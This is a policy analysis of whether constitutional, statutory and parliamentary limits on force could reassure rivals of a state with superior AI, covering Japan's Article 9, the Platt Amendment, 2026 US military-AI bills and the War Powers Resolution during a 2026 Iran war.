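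The strength of Japan's limits depends heavily on who decides whether its survival is at stake. According to the ministry, the government does, judging each case on all the available information. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested in November 2025 that a crisis over Taiwan could qualify, which would allow her to mobilise Japanese forces without any further change in the law (Small Wars Journal, 2026). China would most want Japan's limits to hold during an attack on Taiwan, and the remark "enraged Beijing", according to the ANU Japan Institute's *Defining a 'normal' country*.

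A crisis in the Strait of Hormuz tested the new laws in 2026. Abe had cited a mine blockade of the strait as an example of a threat to Japan's survival, according to ISDP's *Beyond Hormuz*. When the United States went to war with Iran and pressed Japan to help in the strait, Takaichi's government sent no forces. Sahashi (2026), in *Japan’s Security Policy Is Still Caught Between the Alliance and Domestic Reality*, considers the legal limits real but public opinion "more consequential still". Voters' views on distant wars had changed much less than the law. In a March poll, only 9% of respondents supported sending forces before a ceasefire, and 86% opposed the war itself.

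### The argument over amendment in 2026

Takaichi now wants to amend the text as well. Her Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) won two-thirds of the lower house by itself in February 2026. Komeito, which the University of Navarra's *Komeito’s exit and the future of Japanese pacifism* (2026) describes as a pacifist check on the LDP, had left the coalition in October 2025. But Japan Today's *Path to amendment uncertain 80 years after promulgation of Japan Constitution* (2026) reports that the LDP and its new partner, the Japan Innovation Party, lack even a majority in the upper house and disagree about the wording. The LDP would keep Article 9 and add a clause mentioning the Self-Defense Forces, while its partner would delete the paragraph against "war potential" and provide for a national defence force.

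Japanese voters are closely divided over Article 9. Adnkronos' *Majority in Japan Backs Constitutional Amendments* reports a survey in which 42.2% wanted to amend it and 38.6% wanted to leave it alone. Opponents of change had been slightly ahead in the previous survey. Takaichi hopes to have a proposal "in sight" by early 2027, but any amendment will need opposition votes in the upper house.

Japan also has three non-nuclear principles. It will not possess nuclear weapons, produce them or allow them into its territory. Prime Minister Eisaku Sato announced the principles in 1967, and parliament adopted them as a resolution in 1971 without making them law. *Revisiting Japan's Non-Nuclear Principles* (Kuramitsu, 2026) describes how governments got round the third. A secret understanding of 1960 already let American ships carry nuclear weapons through Japanese ports without consulting Tokyo.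 Since the United States would neither confirm nor deny whether a ship carried them, Japanese ministers could say that it had not asked their permission. In 1969 Sato secretly agreed with President Nixon that nuclear weapons could return to Okinawa in an extreme emergency. Between 1968 and 1970 he also had officials explore whether Japan could build its own.

*Japan Mulls Allowing Nuclear Weapons Entry in Emergencies* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the government was considering whether to write an emergency exception into its main security documents while keeping the three non-nuclear principles. It planned to decide by the end of the year. In some ways an open exception would be more honest than a secret one. But Lu (2026), in *Revising the Three Non-Nuclear Principles*, a column for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, calls the plan part of the "salami-slicing" of the postwar order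 and also cites the secret Cold War agreement. China has its own reasons to make Japan look dangerous, but it can now point to a real deception as evidence against Japan's future promises.

### What the United States promised Cuba

Austria and Japan were under foreign occupation when they accepted their limits, but in April 1898 the United States was the stronger party. As Congress prepared to authorise war with Spain over Cuba, Senator Henry Teller of Colorado added a promise to the resolution. The United States disclaimed any intention to exercise "sovereignty, jurisdiction, or control" over the island except to pacify it, and pledged to leave its government to the Cuban people afterwards. The promise answered suspicions in Congress, in Cuba and abroad that the war was an excuse to take territory.

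The United States never annexed Cuba, so it kept that part of the Teller Amendment. But the promise covered no other Spanish colony, and the United States took Puerto Rico, Guam and the Philippines in the peace treaty signed at the end of 1898. The amendment also disclaimed "control" of Cuba, which might have ruled out more than annexation, but it did not define the word, and it let American troops stay until Washington considered the island pacified.

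In March 1901 Congress set the terms for withdrawing those troops. The Platt Amendment required Cuba to accept limits on its treaties and public debt, and to provide land for American naval stations. Cuba also had to let the United States intervene to preserve Cuban independence and maintain a government able to protect life, property and liberty. Cuba's constitutional convention resisted at first, then accepted the terms in June by 16 votes to 11, because the occupation would not end otherwise. The American governor, Leonard Wood, wrote privately that there was "little or no independence left Cuba" under the amendment. American troops left in 1902, but the United States occupied the island again from 1906 to 1909. The two countries cancelled most of the terms in 1934, but the United States still has its naval base at Guantánamo Bay.

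Congress never repealed the Teller Amendment. President William McKinley signed both it and the Platt Amendment, less than three years apart, and could claim that the second fulfilled the first because Cuba was getting its own government. A state with much stronger AI could likewise promise not to attack or annex its rivals, then leave their borders and governments in place while demanding a say over their alliances, weapons and AI programmes. To prevent this, a limit would have to explicitly prohibit such control as well as the use of force. That would be hard to draft, because ordinary diplomacy also involves pressing other countries to change their policies.

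The United States insisted that Cuba put the Platt Amendment's terms in its constitution and then repeat them in a treaty, which Cuba signed in 1903. The Soviet Union asked Austria's government to have parliament confirm the country's neutrality. Both great powers evidently thought that a promise made to them was more reliable when domestic law backed it, though both could also have punished a breach by force.

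### Law, or weakness

Austria, Japan and Cuba were under foreign occupation when they accepted constitutional limits, and Austria and Cuba accepted them partly to get the foreign troops out. In Elster's terms, the stronger states were binding others. The Teller Amendment is the only one of these promises in which a dominant state bound itself, and the United States got around it soon after winning the war.

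Outside help also made restraint easier for Japan. It could give up collective self-defence for decades because the United States had promised to defend it, and its nuclear principles depended on American nuclear weapons elsewhere. As China grew stronger and American protection came to look less certain, Japanese governments loosened the limits. A dominant AI state would need no protector. It would have little to fear, so restraint would be easier for it than for Japan, but no ally or occupier could demand restraint in return for something it needed.

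The law itself did have some influence. For years nearly every Japanese party accepted self-restraint, and governments had to show that each new defence measure fitted the spirit of Article 9, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. This slowed change, and sixty years passed between the founding of the Self-Defense Forces and the cabinet's acceptance of collective self-defence. In Austria, a law written under Soviet pressure became part of the national identity, which may be why it outlived the Soviet Union. But it is hard to tell how much of the restraint came from the legal texts. In Japan, the memory of war and the atomic bombings made people attached to Article 9, and might have made them reluctant to fight even without it.

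These limits also mostly kept Austria and Japan out of wars they had little wish to join. Neither country was giving up a chance of lasting dominance, so their record shows how well a limit holds when the temptation to break it is modest. The limits weakened slowly, and a promise that takes decades to weaken could be enough for a rival that expects to catch up within a few years. But it would be unwise to count on decades if the leader's advantage were growing quickly.

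The countries most likely to lead in AI are also poorly placed to adopt limits of this kind. An American constitutional amendment needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and the agreement of three-quarters of the states, so one on AI would probably come too late, if at all. China has the opposite problem, because the Communist Party can change the constitution when it wants to. In 2018 the national legislature removed the limit on presidential terms by 2,958 votes to 2. The constitution's preamble already opposes "hegemonism" and commits the country to peaceful development, but it names no forbidden act, and Chinese courts cannot strike down government actions.

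## Proposed US laws on military uses of AI

The United States is far more likely to limit military AI by statute than by constitutional amendment, and members of Congress introduced several bills to do so in 2026. Some of their provisions may become law through the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets policy for the armed forces each year. The bills would restrict the use of AI in nuclear launches, surveillance of Americans and weapons that choose their own targets. None would forbid the government from using AI to disarm or subjugate another country.

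### What is already law

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee included rules on military AI in its draft of the defence act for fiscal 2027. It approved the draft by 18 votes to 9, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Summary* (2026). The act then became part of the argument over the war with Iran. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that Senate Democrats blocked the draft in July and that the House passed its own version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. Congress had apparently not finished the act by November, when the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* still cited it by its Senate bill number.

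The laws already in force do much less. The defence act for fiscal 2025 says it is US policy that AI should not compromise the principle that a human must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, but this policy carries no prohibition or penalty. The act for fiscal 2026 includes provisions on assessing AI models and on waivers for autonomous weapons, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. In 2023 members of both parties proposed a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, but Congress did not enact it.

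### Directive 3000.09

The main American rules on autonomous weapons are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and last updated in January 2023. The directive permits autonomous weapons, meaning those that can select and attack targets without further human action once activated. It requires a design that lets commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and it requires senior officials to review many of these weapons before development and again before use. Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the phrase about human judgment has never been clearly defined.

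Directive 3000.09 is an internal order, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. On 5 June President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that included an instruction to the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. A rival that had been reassured by the 2023 version now knows that one administration can undo another's rules.

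The "any lawful use" policy also makes statutes more important. The Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic was about whether a supplier can forbid a use in its contract. If suppliers can no longer do so, the remaining limits are the law and the Pentagon's own policies.

### What the bills would forbid

The three most important proposals are Senate bills. Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* in March, and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the much longer *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* in June. Days later, Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which became the basis of the Senate committee's draft.

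All three bills restrict AI in nuclear launches, but they describe the forbidden step differently. Slotkin's bill bans AI for "the execution of launching or detonating a nuclear weapon", while the Coons-Reed bill bans it for "the decision to initiate the launch". Read literally, Slotkin's wording lets AI advise the president to launch, and the Coons-Reed wording lets AI carry out a launch that a person has ordered. Gillibrand's bill covers execution and also forbids the Pentagon from using AI to select nuclear targets. The Senate committee did not adopt the ban on target selection.

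Gillibrand's bill is inconsistent on nuclear targeting. One section forbids using AI to select nuclear targets, but another lists that use among the "high-consequence" ones that a senior official may approve. The ban is probably the stronger provision, since it says the Pentagon "may not" do it, but a government lawyer looking for an exception could cite the other section.

The surveillance clauses protect people in the United States. Slotkin's bill would stop the Pentagon from using AI to monitor or profile them without a legal basis specific to the individual. The Coons-Reed bill would require a warrant, except for activities that other laws already permit. Gillibrand's bill lists specific practices, such as assigning people threat scores or mapping their routines.

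The Slotkin and Coons-Reed bills would write the directive's standard for autonomous weapons into law by forbidding lethal force without appropriate levels of human judgment. The Coons-Reed bill defines two levels by the risk a weapon poses to human life if it malfunctions, with little or no risk at Level 1 and moderate to high risk at Level 2. These definitions do not specify how much judgment a commander must exercise. The committee's draft is more concrete, partly because it borrows from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly. It requires that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and that the system record how it chose its targets.

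Gillibrand's bill starts from the opposite presumption and would forbid the Pentagon to develop, buy or use any autonomous weapon outside a short list of exceptions. The exceptions include weapons that attack only targets a person has selected; supervised systems that defend bases, ships and aircraft against incoming attacks; systems that intercept surface-to-air missiles; and non-lethal systems, such as jammers, that act against equipment.

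Another bill, Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, would make a named commander accountable for every engagement. It would also bar a drone that lost contact with its operators from choosing new targets.

### How the Pentagon could get an exception

None of the three main bills lets the Secretary of Defense waive the nuclear ban. The rules on autonomous weapons and other sensitive uses are looser, as the table shows. The table also includes an amendment submitted for the House bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

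| Provision | Who can allow the use | Main condition | When Congress hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slotkin: lethal autonomous weapons | The Secretary, for a year at a time | Extraordinary circumstances, and errors no more likely than with trained people | Up to 5 days afterwards |
| House amendment: offensive lethal autonomous weapons | The Secretary | An "imminent threat" to national security | Up to 5 days afterwards |
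| Coons-Reed: weapons without continuous human monitoring | The Secretary, unless a defence committee objects | Safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives | 30 days before |
| Gillibrand: high-consequence uses | An under secretary, the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, or someone more senior | Testing, legal review and records | 15 days before, or up to 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances |
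| Gillibrand: autonomous weapons outside the exceptions | Congress, for three years | A resolution naming the weapon and its mission | Congress must vote first |

Two of these conditions get easier to satisfy as AI improves. Slotkin's waiver requires that a weapon be no more likely than trained people to act against its commander's intent. The Coons-Reed exemption depends on whether an unmonitored weapon is safer than one that a person watches continuously. These tests are sensible for preventing accidents, but a state close to a decisive advantage would probably have weapons that passed both easily, so the limits would be weakest when a rival most needed them.

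The Coons-Reed exemption releases an unmonitored weapon from the bill's reviews but, read literally, not from the separate ban on lethal force without appropriate human judgment. The Pentagon could argue that very little judgment is appropriate for a weapon that performs better alone. The power of a single committee to object is legally doubtful because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot overrule the executive without passing a law. A president might therefore treat the objection as advice.

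The Coons-Reed bill also has smaller loopholes. An approval lasts three years and extends to any "substantially similar" weapon. The Pentagon can also postpone a weapon's updated legal review if it is sending the weapon to a real conflict or if there is a "compelling national interest".

Gillibrand's requirement of a vote would be much harder to bypass. If Congress did nothing, the Pentagon could not field the weapon, whereas under Slotkin's waiver it could proceed unless Congress stopped it. Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI — sort of* reports that, for this reason, John Ramming Chappell, an adviser at the Center for Civilians in Conflict, favours a vote when AI could kill civilians with little human involvement.

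### The arguments over these limits

The ban on nuclear launches by AI is the easiest to defend. A mistaken launch would be catastrophic, and Slotkin's office argues in its summary, *AI Guardrails Act*, that the decision should belong "solely with the Commander in Chief, not machines". But the ban would change little in the short term. The United States already promised in its 2022 nuclear policy to keep a person involved in such decisions, and no president has much reason to hand this power to software. A statute would, however, prevent a later administration from quietly dropping the promise.

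Autonomous weapons are more contentious because limits on them could deprive the United States of a military advantage. Some defensive systems have to react faster than a person can, so all the main bills allow them. Human review also slows offensive operations. American forces used AI targeting tools to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first day of the war with Iran, and they might have struck fewer if people had examined each one more carefully. Supporters of limits answer that somebody must be accountable for killing.

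The administration wants as few restrictions as possible. Under Hegseth's policy, the law is the only limit a supplier may insist on, and Trump said in an executive order that the government will not "stifle" AI innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". Even Coons and Reed, who sponsor the limits, warn in their summary of the bill, also titled *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026*, that fielding AI too slowly "risks ceding decisive military advantage" to China and Russia.

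Other critics think the bills permit too much. Roberto González, an anthropologist who studies military technology, told Responsible Statecraft that the undefined word "appropriate" could make Slotkin's ban meaningless. He also objected that Gillibrand's bill lets political appointees approve dangerous uses. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association called the exceptions in both bills "very strict" because senior officials would have to justify each one. He conceded, however, that a determined Pentagon will always get around Congress.

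A vague standard has some advantages, because the level of supervision that suits a missile interceptor would be reckless for a drone hunting people in a city. But under Slotkin's bill and the Senate draft, the Pentagon would usually decide what is appropriate. González also asks what would happen to personnel who broke these laws, which is harder to answer because none of the three main bills provides a penalty of its own. The Boland Amendments didn't provide one either.

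Checking compliance would also take people and money. The Senate draft relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to confirm that AI weapons work as intended, but the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

The criticism that such laws permit more than they forbid applies most to the Senate draft. The Coons-Reed text makes it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses of autonomy and artificial intelligence capabilities to the extent practicable". Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the draft also directs the department to prepare to use AI agents (software that carries out tasks by itself) "at scale and speed". The House version is even more permissive. It calls for the Pentagon to update its own directive and consider many of the same issues, but leaves most of the details to the department.

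A short list of bans could widen what officials feel free to do. If the Pentagon may make "any lawful use" of a model and Congress has prohibited three uses, officials can argue that Congress considered the matter and chose to allow all other uses. This argument is weaker against Gillibrand's bill on autonomous weapons, because the bill forbids them unless they fit an exception.

### How a rival might read them

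These bills contain many rules about who must make a decision and very few about what they may decide. That matters to a Chinese official who wants to know whether the United States could use superior AI to destroy China's nuclear forces. A president who personally ordered such a strike, with commanders reviewing each target, could comply with every nuclear and autonomous-weapons clause in the Coons-Reed bill.

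Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to select nuclear targets comes closest to limiting a US strike on China's mobile missile launchers. Because the launchers move, a nuclear strike on them would need a constantly updated target list, and AI could update it much faster than people. The ban would make it harder to keep the list current. But it covers only the selection of targets, so the Pentagon could still let AI find the launchers and have an officer approve the list. The Pentagon could also attack the launchers with conventional missiles, which the nuclear clause does not cover.

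Gillibrand's ban on autonomous weapons might help too, since a drone swarm that found and attacked launchers on its own would need a vote of Congress. But the bill allows semi-autonomous weapons, so an operator could still select each launcher on AI's advice and then send one to attack it. Some of the bill's exceptions would also be useful to an attacker. Systems that shoot down surface-to-air missiles protect aircraft over enemy territory, and non-lethal jamming could blind the radars that warn of an attack.

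Cyberattacks are an even larger gap. The Coons-Reed bill exempts autonomous cyber tools from its policy and reviews if officials reasonably judge them "non-lethal in nature". An attack that disabled a country's nuclear command system might kill nobody and still leave that country at the attacker's mercy. Gillibrand's bill covers AI used in cyber operations against outside systems, but requires only senior approval, testing and notice to Congress.

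The bills also do not limit missile defence enough to reassure a rival. They treat interceptors as the least troubling kind of autonomous weapon. The Senate's November spending bill provides $35.6 billion for air and missile defence. The Senate's draft defence act would also authorise work on two new theatre-range nuclear weapons, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. A foreign planner would probably pay more attention to the missile defence funding and the nuclear work than to the AI clauses in the same bills.

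The three bills do not address coercion. They would not stop a government from using AI to work out which threats would most frighten a rival, and then making demands like those of the Platt Amendment. The bills apply to the Department of Defense, so they might not cover the CIA, much as National Security Council staff claimed that the Boland Amendments did not cover them.

The human-judgment rules would still benefit a rival. If people must review targets and supervise weapons, more of them would know about an attack beforehand and could refuse to take part or reveal the plan. The benefit is modest because soldiers generally follow orders that military lawyers have approved, but it gives a rival a reason to prefer strict versions of these rules.

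Schiff's bill would also require the Pentagon to publish any change to its ethical principles for AI at least 30 days before the change took effect, which would give outsiders a little warning. Gillibrand's 15-day notices go to congressional committees, so a rival might never see them.

The sponsors were not trying to reassure China. Slotkin introduced her bill by saying that "we must win the AI race against China", according to her office's announcement, *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use* (2026). The bill's opening section adds that the United States must adopt AI aggressively to keep its "global military preeminence". This language may be needed to win votes, but a rival could reasonably take it as describing what the AI is for.

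Gillibrand's bill bans a category of weapon and requires Congress to approve exceptions by name. To reassure rivals, Congress could similarly ban any AI-enabled operation meant to disable another state's nuclear forces or their command systems unless Congress approved it, regardless of who ordered it or which agency carried it out. The law would have to define such operations carefully, since the Pentagon would want to keep options against a country that was about to launch.

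### Bills that regulate AI developers

Other bills in Congress address frontier AI (the most capable models), mostly by regulating the companies that build it. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three of them, none of which is law. The FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require official approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

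These proposals could make the United States safer from accidents and misuse, but they might alarm a rival. The US government would learn about the strongest models earlier and have more say over who else could use them. A government that blocked a model's public release on safety grounds might still want it for the armed forces, unless the law ruled that out. A rival that already regards American companies as an extension of the state would see them as even more closely tied to it.

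The SAFE AI Act would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. Fear of a preventive attack depends partly on how quickly power shifts, so a slower American advance that outsiders could verify might reassure a rival more than a ban on particular uses would. But the government would decide whether to impose the limits, and could presumably lift them.

### Other countries' laws

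Like some other governments, the United States leaves military AI mostly to executive policy. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Britain relies on Ministry of Defence policy, which ministers can revise without new legislation. China's published AI rules mainly govern companies and services for the public, and no published Chinese statute appears to restrict how its armed forces use AI. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the statement created no domestic law in either country. An American ban on AI-enabled disarming strikes would therefore have no foreign counterpart at first, an objection its opponents in Congress would raise.

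## Requiring the legislature's consent before force is used

Gillibrand's bill would require a vote of Congress before the Pentagon fields certain autonomous weapons. A broader law could require a vote before the president uses force with any weapon. A rival would then have less to fear from an aggressive president, provided that Congress refused its consent and the president could not act without it. The War Powers Resolution has been law in the United States since 1973, but it has seldom stopped a president, and the war with Iran that began in February 2026 shows why.

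### The War Powers Resolution

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and makes the president commander in chief. In November 1973, in the wake of the Vietnam War, Congress passed the War Powers Resolution over President Nixon's veto, as the Congressional Research Service's *Understanding the War Powers Resolution* (2025) recounts. The law sets out four steps:

1. The president consults Congress "in every possible instance" before sending forces into hostilities.
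2. Within 48 hours of sending them into hostilities, or into a situation where fighting is clearly imminent, the president reports to Congress.
3. Within 60 days of that report, or of the date it was due, the president must end the operation unless Congress has declared war, authorised the operation, extended the deadline or become physically unable to meet. The president can take up to 30 more days if the troops need them to withdraw safely.
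4. At any time, Congress can order the forces out by a concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass and the president does not sign.

The 60-day limit is close to a rule of consent, because the operation must stop if Congress does nothing. But it takes effect two months after the fighting starts.

The fourth step lost most of its legal effect in 1983. In *INS v. Chadha*, the House of Representatives had voted on its own to overrule immigration officials who let a foreign student stay in the United States. The Supreme Court held that Congress can impose new legal obligations only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president, who may veto it. Most lawyers think the ruling also means that a concurrent resolution cannot force a president to withdraw troops. Congress responded by creating a fast Senate procedure for joint resolutions, which have the force of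 law but which the president can veto.

Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto and stop a war the president wants, so 34 senators can keep one going. Just Security, a website on national security law, calls this a complete inversion of the constitutional design, in which the president needs a majority in Congress to go to war. No war powers resolution has ever overcome a veto, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

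Some lawyers dispute that *Chadha* applies here. The advocacy group Demand Progress argues that the immigration law let Congress take back a power it had delegated, whereas the power to start a war was never the president's. No court has ruled on the question.

### What presidents call less than war

Presidents of both parties have claimed that some uses of force need no vote in Congress. Anderson (2026), in *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran*, sets out the test that government lawyers now apply. The president must reasonably believe that the operation serves an important national interest, and its expected "nature, scope, and duration" must fall short of war. The lawyers define war as prolonged and substantial fighting, usually with significant risk to American troops over a long period.

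Barack Obama's administration made a related argument about Libya in 2011. American forces joined an air campaign there in March, and the 60 days ran out in May. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, told senators that the campaign did not amount to "hostilities", partly because American casualties and escalation were unlikely. On 24 June the House voted 295 to 123 against authorising the operation, then 238 to 180 against cutting off much of its funding. The campaign continued until October.

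In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France fired missiles at Syrian chemical weapons sites in a one-night operation. Justice Department lawyers concluded that it was not war in the constitutional sense. The Trump administration likewise held that it needed no congressional vote for its strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and the Senate rejected a resolution on further action 53 to 47. In *Was the Iran Strike Constitutional*, Goldsmith (2025) observes that the War Powers Resolution does not constrain a president in the first 60 days. Goldsmith also discusses legal scholar Curtis Bradley's view that past practice supports short engagements without substantial ground troops.

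In January 2026 American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and even Republican leaders in Congress had no advance notice, the Associated Press (2026) reported. Justice Department lawyers argued that the raid did not amount to war, partly because officials had assured them there was no plan for a long operation. A resolution to limit further action failed when Vice President JD Vance broke a 50–50 tie in the Senate (*Senate Republicans Flip, Back Trump's Venezuela Venture in War Powers Vote*, 2026). Just Security published a critique arguing that the lawyers could easily have used the same material to advise against the raid.

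This test would work badly against a state with a large AI advantage, because the president would have less need for a vote as the advantage its rival feared grew. The test depends heavily on how long the fighting lasts and how much danger American troops face, and better AI could reduce both. Suppose drones and cyber tools could disable a rival's nuclear forces in a few hours. Government lawyers would have trouble calling the attack anything but war if officials expected retaliation, but could compare it with the Syrian strikes if officials were confident there would be none.

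### The war with Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. *The Law of Going to War with Iran, Redux* (Anderson 2026) reports that the opening strikes killed Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei and more than 40 senior security officials. Congress had not voted, and negotiations over Iran's nuclear programme were still under way.

President Trump reported to Congress on 2 March, so the 60 days ended on 1 May. On that day he wrote that hostilities had "terminated", since the two sides had not exchanged fire after a ceasefire on 7 April. But the United States was still blockading Iranian ports, and on 19 April its forces had fired on and boarded an Iranian vessel. At a meeting summarised in Brookings' *The Iran War and the War Powers Resolution* (2026), Tess Bridgeman, a former lawyer at the National Security Council, argued that the 60-day count had never stopped.

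Earlier presidents had also treated pauses in fighting as the end of hostilities, so that the next attack would start a new 60-day period. Anderson (2026) explains in *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days* that they generally did this for strikes they could present as separate. This reading would suit a government that wanted to coerce a rival through a series of short AI-enabled cyberattacks, because each attack might end within hours and none would reach the 60-day limit.

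Congress at first sided with the president. In early March the Senate rejected a resolution against the war by 53 votes to 47 (JURIST, *US Senate rejects war powers resolution on Iran*, 2026), and the next day the House rejected another by 219 to 212 (The Washington Times, 2026). By mid-April the margin in the House had narrowed to one vote, 214 to 213 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *House narrowly rejects resolution directing Trump to end ‘hostilities’ in Iran*, 2026).

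Support for withdrawal grew in Congress as the war became less popular and passed the legal deadline. On 3 June the House passed a concurrent resolution directing Trump to withdraw, by 215 votes to 208, and on 23 June the Senate agreed by 50 to 48 (Zengerle, Reuters, 2026). It was the first time both chambers had used this procedure together. The White House said the measure had "no significance" (ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump*, 2026), and the forces stayed.

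The majority was also fragile. Democrats took advantage of Republican absences to hold the Senate vote (Jewish Insider's *Senate approves House-passed Iran war powers resolution in largely symbolic move*, 2026). A day later the Senate rejected another measure against the war. In July the House passed a second resolution by 214 to 208, but one in the Senate failed by 49 to 47 (Michigan Public's *For a 2nd time, House approves resolution to end the war*, 2026). On 19 November the Senate rejected another by 51 to 48 (Project Euthyna's *Senate rejects measure to end U.S. military involvement in Iran war, 48-51*, 2026).

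By then, Democrats had won control of both chambers, starting in January 2027. Anderson (2026) writes in *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War* that they will still be far short of the votes to override a veto and so will probably have to attach limits to legislation Trump needs.

Congress did have some influence. Anderson argues that its resolutions against the war weakened the president's claim that Congress accepts such uses of force, and may have made judges more willing to hear a lawsuit. Courts have usually avoided these cases, and individual members of Congress rarely have the right to sue, though a soldier ordered to fight would have a better chance. In Trump's first term, opponents of American involvement in Yemen's war could not override his veto, but they later got some limits into the annual defence legislation.

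All of these routes take months, and a rival that fears a decisive attack worries mainly about the first day. Khamenei was dead before Congress could vote. It is also harder for legislators to stop a war than to refuse to start one. Zeale (2026) reports that Senator Lisa Murkowski, a Republican who came to support withdrawal, had voted against seven earlier resolutions because she thought an abrupt exit would endanger American troops. She would not have faced that concern in a vote before the attack.

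### Consent beforehand in Germany and Britain

In July 1994 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the government must, in principle, get the approval of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, before an armed deployment abroad. Under the Parliamentary Participation Act of 2005, the government submits a request stating the mission's purpose, area, legal basis, duration, cost and maximum number of soldiers. The Bundestag can approve or reject the request but not amend it, and it can later withdraw its approval. For small, low-risk missions, approval is automatic unless members ask for a debate within seven days.

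If the danger is too urgent for a vote, the government may act first and seek approval immediately afterwards. In 2011 German soldiers flew into Libya and evacuated 132 people. The operation was over before the Bundestag could consider it, and in 2015 the Constitutional Court ruled that the government did not have to seek approval for a mission that had already ended. The government still had to inform the Bundestag promptly, and the court said it could itself review whether the emergency had been real.

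That exception is sensible for a rescue, but if it were applied to an AI-enabled disarming strike, a government could avoid the vote by finishing quickly. It is also unclear whether a cyberattack launched from a base in Germany would need a mandate, because the German law concerns soldiers deployed abroad.

The Bundestag has almost always approved the military deployments that governments requested. In November 2001 Chancellor Gerhard Schröder combined the vote on sending troops to fight terrorism after the September 11 attacks with a vote of confidence in his government, and won by only ten votes. Some members who disliked the mission supported it to keep him in office. But the record of approvals probably understates the Bundestag's influence, because governments usually don't request votes they expect to lose.

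A legislature can stop an attack even without the legal power to do so, as Britain's did in 2013. British governments can use force under the royal prerogative, a set of powers inherited from the monarch. After a chemical attack near Damascus that August, Prime Minister David Cameron asked the House of Commons to support military action in principle. He lost by 285 votes to 272 and said that he would respect the result. Two days later Obama announced that he would seek a vote of Congress before striking Syria. He never got one, because Russia and the United States agreed on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons.

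The British practice soon proved easy to avoid. In 2018 Theresa May joined the American and French strikes on Syria without asking the Commons first, arguing that speed and secrecy mattered. Members debated the attack two days later. The custom gives rivals little reassurance, because a prime minister who expects to lose the vote can choose not to hold one.

### Statistical evidence on legislatures and the use of force

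William Howell and Jon Pevehouse compared the number of American uses of force in each quarter from 1945 to 2000 with the strength of the president's party in Congress. Presidents used major force less often when their party was weaker, but there was no such relationship for minor uses of force. In their 2007 book, *While Dangers Gather*, they also found that presidents facing a stronger opposition were less likely to respond to a foreign crisis with force, and took longer when they did.

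Douglas Kriner's *After the Rubicon* (2010) used case studies and statistics on major American military actions since 1945 to examine what happens after a war begins. It found that opposition in Congress tended to shorten these actions. Legislators rarely ended a war by law, but their hearings, proposed restrictions and public criticism made it more politically damaging to continue.

These findings are encouraging because they concern what presidents did rather than what the law allowed. But they are correlations, and presidents may have faced different crises when their parties were weak. They also suggest that Congress has the most influence over large operations and long wars. Executive Functions' *Law is Irrelevant to the U.S. Attack on Iran* argues that Congress has occasionally constrained presidents, as over Vietnam, Lebanon in 1983 and Somalia in 1993, but usually only after a disaster.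 If an AI-enabled attack succeeded within a day, Congress would have no long war to oppose and no disaster to react to.

Parliaments' formal powers vary widely, and researchers comparing countries have found mixed results. Dirk Peters and Wolfgang Wagner recorded whether parliament could veto a military mission in each of 49 democracies between 1989 and 2004. Several central European countries relaxed their requirements for parliamentary approval around the time they joined NATO, partly to act more quickly with their allies.

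Sandra Dieterich, Hartwig Hummel and Stefan Marschall studied European countries' involvement in the 2003 Iraq war and found that those with stronger parliamentary war powers tended to be less involved. Wagner later compared several interventions, from Kosovo to the campaign against Islamic State, and found at most a weak link between a parliamentary veto and staying out of the conflict.

The Iraq war was unusually unpopular in Europe, which may explain the difference. In Turkey, where the public strongly opposed the war, parliament voted on 1 March 2003 on whether to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkish territory. More members voted for the motion than against it, but abstentions left it just short of the required majority, and the United States invaded without a northern front. A formal veto seems to matter most when the public already opposes the operation, so it may do less to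 prevent an attack that promises a quick victory over a feared adversary, which might be popular.

### Attacks that a war powers law might miss

Even a strict law would not restrain an attack that fell outside its definition of war. Patell and Guest illustrate this with the War Powers Consultation Act, a reform proposed in 2014. It would have covered combat operations by members of the armed forces that lasted more than a week, or that the president expected to last that long. An AI-enabled first strike, the attack a rival would fear most, might involve no soldiers in combat, and the president could expect it to be over in an afternoon, so the act might not apply.

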